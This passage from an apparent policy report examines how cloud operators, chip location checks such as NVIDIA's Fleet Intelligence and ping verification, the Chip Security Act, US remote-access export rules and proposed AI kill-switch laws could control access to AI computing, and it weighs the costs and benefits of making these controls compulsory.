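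The proposal gives operators four roles: protecting models from theft, recording who uses how much computing, verifying what customers report, and enforcing the rules. To enforce them, an operator could close a customer's account, or it could stop a single computing job, slow it down, or hold it until the customer shows that it has the right approval.

Operators already have much of the information they would need, because they bill for usage. The operator knows that the hospital's job used 64 accelerators for 30 days. If each can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the job can't have used more than about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The paper uses the example of an American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The hospital's maximum is about 600 times lower, and the operator can establish this without looking at patient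 records. According to Heim and colleagues, patterns of hardware use would probably also let operators distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model.

But billing data can't show whether a model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible", but found that operators couldn't yet single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The operator has a very effective switch but poor information about when to use it. If one job looks suspicious, the operator might close the hospital's whole account, which would also stop its appointment system.

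Confidential computing makes this harder because it hides the code and data that the operator would need to see. Heim and colleagues hope that it could eventually help by letting customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. For example, a hospital might prove that it had trained only on approved records. Someone would have to specify in advance which facts matter, and a customer with something to hide would have no reason to offer the proof unless the rules required it.

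### Privacy, market power and foreign tenants

Heim and colleagues expect the privacy cost to be limited because their proposal covers only the few companies that train or run the largest models. European data-protection law also gives individuals much more protection than companies. That is reassuring for the hospital's patients as long as operators collect only usage figures. But records collected for one purpose can attract requests for other uses. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Encryption with keys that the operator doesn't have is a better safeguard than a promise to collect little, because it prevents the operator from handing over readable data.

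Market power is a harder problem because several of the largest operators also develop AI or have invested in companies that do. An operator could be strict with a competitor and lenient with a partner. Heim and colleagues accept that operators and developers with close ties would have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps licences for operators.

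Cloud operators can already favour their own work without citing safety. The Information (2026) reported in April that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers, leaving smaller firms to compete for the rest at higher prices. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the big cloud providers it relies on compete with it and could put their own products first, including in access to computing. Under a safety rule, such an operator would have a respectable reason to refuse a rival, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason.

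The operator should be able to act first in an emergency, but someone independent should hear the appeal. Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and correction, along with formal rules on when developers may have access to computing at a given scale. An appeal over a training job could take a few days without much harm if the operator preserved the checkpoints, but a hospital's live diagnostic service would need an answer within hours.

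Enforcement by one operator is easy to evade, as the Israeli unit's move suggests. A developer could also split a large training run among several operators so that each sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to share information. This would catch more evasion, but mistakes would do much more harm. A company that one operator suspends by mistake can now try to rent from another, but if operators shared a list of banned customers, they might all refuse it.

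Foreign tenants also have to worry that the operator may take orders from a government other than their own. Nayara lost its email even though Microsoft pointed to no Indian law it had broken. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, foreign governments may stop trusting its cloud companies, and customers and operators may move to countries with looser rules.

In November 2026 the United States issued a rule requiring data centres worldwide to check their customers. An operator needs an American licence to give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power from covered chips. The rule can apply to chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS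 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a Chinese hospital renting 64 would be well below it. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The US government previously advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, because the operator sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether Congress has given the government authority to change that. If the new rule survives, an American official could end a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia by refusing a licence, without any switch in the chip. The operator would have to stop the job or risk losing its supply of new chips.

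A tenant can reduce its dependence on a foreign government by keeping its master key and a recent checkpoint in its own country. It can also arrange for a second operator in another country to take over the job. But if that operator uses the same chips, it offers little protection against the American rule, because the rule covers the hardware wherever it is.

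## When an optional control becomes compulsory

A control can become compulsory without any change to the chip or the code. In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced its monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service. By the end of November 2026 NVIDIA was telling specialist cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to use it, and Congress was close to requiring some kind of location check on exported AI chips. These checks can't turn a chip off, but a bill planned for 2027 would stop advanced chips from working without a valid licence.

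### How Fleet Intelligence stopped being optional

NVIDIA first described Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. A small open-source program on each server would send data from the GPUs to a dashboard hosted by NVIDIA, but it could not change the GPUs' settings. NVIDIA advertised the service as a way to find overheating machines and failing parts, and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether this would help against smuggling.

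The finished version came out in May 2026. It collects each GPU's power use, temperature, errors and workload, and monitors the network and the links between GPUs. NVIDIA says customers can save a sample of the output or read the source code to see what the program sends. The company also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users and plans to use it to predict failures. Some of this information is more sensitive than a location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports compulsory location checks, points out that patterns of power use could reveal when a company is training a model.

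In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol their chips to be official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. According to Infobae, which relayed the report, partners get a public endorsement and preferential access to chips. American officials believe that smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of hardware to Chinese companies, mostly through that region. By default, the software did not require customers to share their chips' location with NVIDIA or the US government. An NVIDIA spokesman had said earlier that regulators who wanted the data would ask the users directly.

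On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. NVIDIA now described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, audits them. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress that week.

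A customer who inspected the source code in May could have confirmed that the program only read data. But the customer could not have learned from the code that using the program would become a condition of doing business, because that change came from NVIDIA's sales policy.

### What an operator risks by removing it

An operator can uninstall the program and its GPUs will keep running, because they don't need it to start or to do their work.

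The risk is commercial, because an operator in Southeast Asia could lose its partner status and, with it, preferential access to new chips. TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that NVIDIA's November announcement gave no start date, no method for verifying locations and no contractual consequences for operators. Before signing, an operator should ask whether NVIDIA could also withhold repairs or security fixes, which would harm machines the operator had already paid for.

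This kind of pressure works best on companies that are growing, because an operator that plans to double its fleet next year needs its supplier much more than one that has all the chips it wants. A smuggler who has already moved the hardware to China has no reason to install the program.

The requirement also leaves out some buyers, such as foreign companies that buy accelerators for their own research, because they aren't neoclouds. A smuggler might set up such a company as a front. NVIDIA says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these fronts.

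### Finding a chip by signal delay

The software estimates location from the time that messages take to travel between the chip and servers elsewhere, according to Infobae. A more formal version of such a check, often called a ping, would work like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
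3. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. It calculates the greatest distance from which the chip could have answered that quickly.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. The chip can therefore be no more than 100 × (t − s) kilometres away by fibre, where t is the total time in milliseconds and s is the time the chip needs to sign. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after six milliseconds and signing took one, the chip is within 500 kilometres. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

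An owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply. No one can make it appear nearer without defeating the signature, because the reply can't travel faster than light. Network congestion also delays replies and can make an honest owner's chip appear too far away, so the landmark should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Doing this with one landmark requires an unexplained delay of less than 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark must be close to the data centre and the signing time must be known precisely. With a looser limit, a landmark in Singapore can still rule out that the chip is in Shenzhen, but a landmark in Hanoi cannot rule out that it is in China, because the border is only about 150 kilometres away.

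The check also assumes that the private key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it, which would undermine the result. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in the hardware, and report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying GPUs. But their tests were small, and a regulator would need to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

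*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest recent assessment. It compared pings with alternatives such as inventory software and video inspections, judging each by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable it was. It preferred pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concluded that such a system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that the system's serious shortcomings had received too little attention.

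CSET would have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmarks. This avoids relying on a vendor that profits from each sale or an owner that may be hiding something. The owner would then control only its own end of the check.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November.

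On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the act's inclusion in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Congress had not yet released the final text or held the last votes, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one is very likely to pass.

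Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department must, within a year of the bill becoming law, require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It could be a ping, a certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, or an inspection. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users.

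Inspections matter for data centres that keep their machines offline, because those machines can't answer pings. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections. The objection is a good one, because a smuggler who knows the date can bring chips back for the inspector to count, just as an owner who can predict an attestation check can turn a lock back on in time. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring some unannounced inspections.

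Supporters also see a benefit for honest buyers. A July 2025 draft in the files of the House Rules Committee suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to foreign partners. This is plausible, but the draft would not guarantee more chips to buyers that accept location checks.

### Whether owner-controlled software can be a backdoor

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location software under the owner's control would not be a backdoor by NVIDIA's 2025 standard. It adds that the software would confirm a chip's approximate location without showing what the chip was computing. Under the bill, the companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

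The organisation is right about the technical definition, because these checks would be public. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* agrees that they need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but suggests that NVIDIA is really worried about keeping its overseas customers' trust. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer might not care much about the definition, because even a documented program would serve American officials by helping them find the buyer's machines.

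The organisation is less convincing when it says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the clause it quotes, nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.) With that wording, the act would give the Commerce Department no mandate to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a vendor from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

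The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, attacked the bill on other grounds, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

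There is other evidence that the basic technique works. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on NVIDIA's H100, and Fleet Intelligence is now available to customers for free. It is therefore hard to defend calling the technique infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner reveals little about how the check would perform against a smuggler. The trade associations want tests on a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that nobody can run such tests while the industry opposes deployment. CSET's proposal would get around this by letting companies start with whatever method they prefer. After a trial period, BIS would choose which methods to require.

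### Foster's licence check

A ping can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it can't stop the chip from running there. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting without a licence under the export rules. The Chip Security Act covers the tracking. According to Infobae and Ynet, he now intends to introduce the licence requirement in 2027, which would make advanced chips verify a licence before they can operate.

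The details will determine how much power the licence gives its issuer. If a chip checks its licence only at startup, a running server would keep working after the government revoked the licence, until the next restart. If the licence also expires, as in the designs described earlier, the government could stop a running chip by refusing to renew it. The bill would also have to settle whether the regulator or the vendor signs licences, how an owner can appeal, and what happens when the signing service is down.

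Customers who already own chips would have to install new firmware to add the check, and they could refuse. The law would therefore affect new chips first, and older chips would become more valuable to smugglers.

Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027, which should help his bill. But chipmakers would have a much stronger case against licence checks than they had against location pings, because a failed licence check can stop a hospital's computers, while a failed location check produces a false report.

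*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, anticipated this progression, describing how regulators might one day combine location data with remote lockdown or throttling once chips had the necessary mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reported that a draft of the Chip Security Act put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A government that knows where every chip is will find it easier to argue for the power to disable chips that are somewhere they shouldn't be, though location checks don't inevitably lead to off-switches.

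### Rules on who may rent the chips

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentioned in the previous section, deals with this case. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment.

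The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Its threshold of about 750 H100s is officially 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. According to National Law Review, the limit applies across linked data centres. An operator would therefore exceed it by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two sites that share work.

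A customer's growth can also take an operator over the limit. For example, a Malaysian operator might rent 600 H100s to a Chinese company without needing a licence. If the customer later asks for 300 more, the operator has to get a licence or refuse. Operators that were already over the limit have a 90-day period to get a licence, which ends around 17 February 2027. Those that miss the deadline may face restrictions on future exports.

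Exporters also have to identify their customers' customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its tenants, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Separately, chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

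Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, are exempt. This exemption is hard to apply with confidential computing, because it depends on what a job does, and a tenant may have encrypted the job so that the operator can't see. The operator would have to rely on the tenant's word, or ask the tenant to prove the job's purpose without revealing its data.

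The owner keeps all its controls over the hardware and may have to use them to end a tenant's access. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to issue the rule. It notes that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed new authority from Congress. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law to authorise it. The defence package that contains the Chip Security Act also has provisions on remote access by Chinese AI companies, which might settle whether BIS has that authority.

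### Who would have to hold a shutdown switch

Export rules are meant to keep chips away from certain users. Other proposals would ensure that AI developers can shut down their own systems in an emergency.

California came close to imposing such a duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required AI companies to build in kill switches, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order that sets up a panel of experts to draft a safety guide. According to The Indian Express (2026), the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI and study how one might work. The order does not require any company to install one.

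The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in late July 2026, would require developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that threaten catastrophic damage. Developers would have to maintain the switch, but the Department of Homeland Security could also use it when necessary. In September, The Indian Express described the bill as stalled.

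Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, saying that people must remain in control of complex AI. Eight days earlier the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name, ITPro reported. Any of these bills that haven't passed by the time the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

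None of these proposals would need an off-switch inside a chip. A developer could stop its own model through the scheduler or by withdrawing its users' credentials. If the developer rented the servers and its own commands failed, it would need the cloud operator's help. A law that covers only developers should therefore at least require them to arrange this help in advance, so that whoever is on shift at the operator knows which servers to turn off.

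It also matters whether officials could only order a shutdown or could carry it out themselves. If they give an order, the developer's engineers can choose the least damaging way to comply and point out a mistake before anything stops. Direct access would be faster if a developer refused, but officials would need credentials that an attacker could steal. A reasonable law would let officials issue a binding order, with a short deadline and a quick appeal, and leave the credentials with the developer.

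Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt AI-dependent businesses overnight, and could do economic harm if officials triggered it too readily or without clear standards. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, pointed out that AI also runs on phones and laptops, where a developer's switch may not reach. This objection is weaker against a law aimed at the largest models, which don't fit on a phone.

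### The case for compulsion

Voluntary controls don't cover people who choose not to use them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. That is more than the minimum number of GPUs that NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence covered in 2026. NVIDIA disputes the scale of the problem, saying the known diversion is tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. CSET accepts that smuggling is happening but says nobody knows the exact volume.

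Compulsion also makes a refusal more informative. In a hypothetical market of 100 cloud companies, five smuggle chips. If location checks are optional, perhaps 60 honest companies accept them and the smugglers don't. That leaves 40 companies without checks, of which one in eight is a smuggler. An agency that can inspect seven companies would expect to find about one smuggler. If the checks are compulsory and only the smugglers and two honest companies refuse, the same seven inspections would find all five smugglers.

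Some smugglers would enrol and then divert part of their stock. The agency would need to know how many chips each company had bought and investigate any chips that stopped responding. Even so, diverting chips would become riskier and more expensive.

A law can also help a vendor that wants to add location checks but fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't. If every American chipmaker has to include the checks, none will lose sales to another because of them. They could still lose sales to Chinese chipmakers, which the law doesn't cover.

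### The case against it

Compulsory controls can create security risks for people who have done nothing wrong. A central service that tracks every exported chip would hold a valuable map of the world's AI data centres. A central licensing service would recreate Reber's single point of failure.

A false alarm also does far more harm if it stops the chip than if it only triggers a report. At the earlier rate of one false alarm in 1,000 checks, daily location checks on 100,000 GPUs would give investigators about 100 mistaken reports a day. If each failed check stopped the chip instead, a job that needs 1,024 GPUs would have about a 64% chance of being interrupted each day (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Owners could therefore tolerate a licence check only if it were far more reliable than a location check.

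Foreign owners have political reasons to object as well. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that letting BIS, or companies acting for it, track and remotely disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States, and doubts that other countries would accept it. China's suspicion of the H20, which arose before any law required tracking, supports that doubt. A US government could use the power against smugglers, and a later one could use it in a trade dispute with an ally.

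These objections are much stronger against licence checks than location checks. A false or malicious location report can embarrass an owner or start an investigation, but the owner can respond by allowing an inspection. If a licence check stops the chips, the owner loses money while disputing it. Licence checks might be worth that risk if they reliably stopped smugglers, but the version that could run on existing chips is open to physical attack, so well-funded smugglers might break it while honest owners would still suffer every outage.

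Compulsory location checks are easier to defend, provided that inspections are unpredictable, use of the data is strictly limited, and owners have an alternative to the software. Congress would do better to see how these checks perform before it gives anyone the power to stop a chip.

### What the owner could still turn off

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Can the owner turn it off? |
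|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence for other customers | Available, optional | Nothing | Yes, by uninstalling it |
| Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US | Announced, without a start date | Monitoring software that can support location audits | Yes, but perhaps at the cost of future chips |
| Chip Security Act | In the defence package, awaiting final votes | A way to check whether exported chips have been diverted | Possibly the software, if the Commerce Department accepts inspections instead |
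| Foster's licence check | Planned for 2027 | A valid licence before an advanced chip can operate | No, unless the bill provides for it |
| Remote-access rule | In force | A US licence to give certain foreign companies large amounts of computing | There is no device to turn off |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stalled in September | Developers must be able to shut down their AI systems | The developer must keep the switch working; the bill is not aimed at chip owners |

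Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would decide how much choice owners have. If it accepted several ways to verify a chip's location, an owner who distrusted the software could remove it and allow inspections instead. If it required pings for every chip that can reach the internet, the owner could still read the code but could not lawfully stop using it.

None of the measures in the table works like California's phone law, which makes a lock compulsory for the manufacturer and optional for the user. A similar law for accelerators could help against theft, though not smuggling, by requiring vendors to include a lock for which only the owner holds the key.
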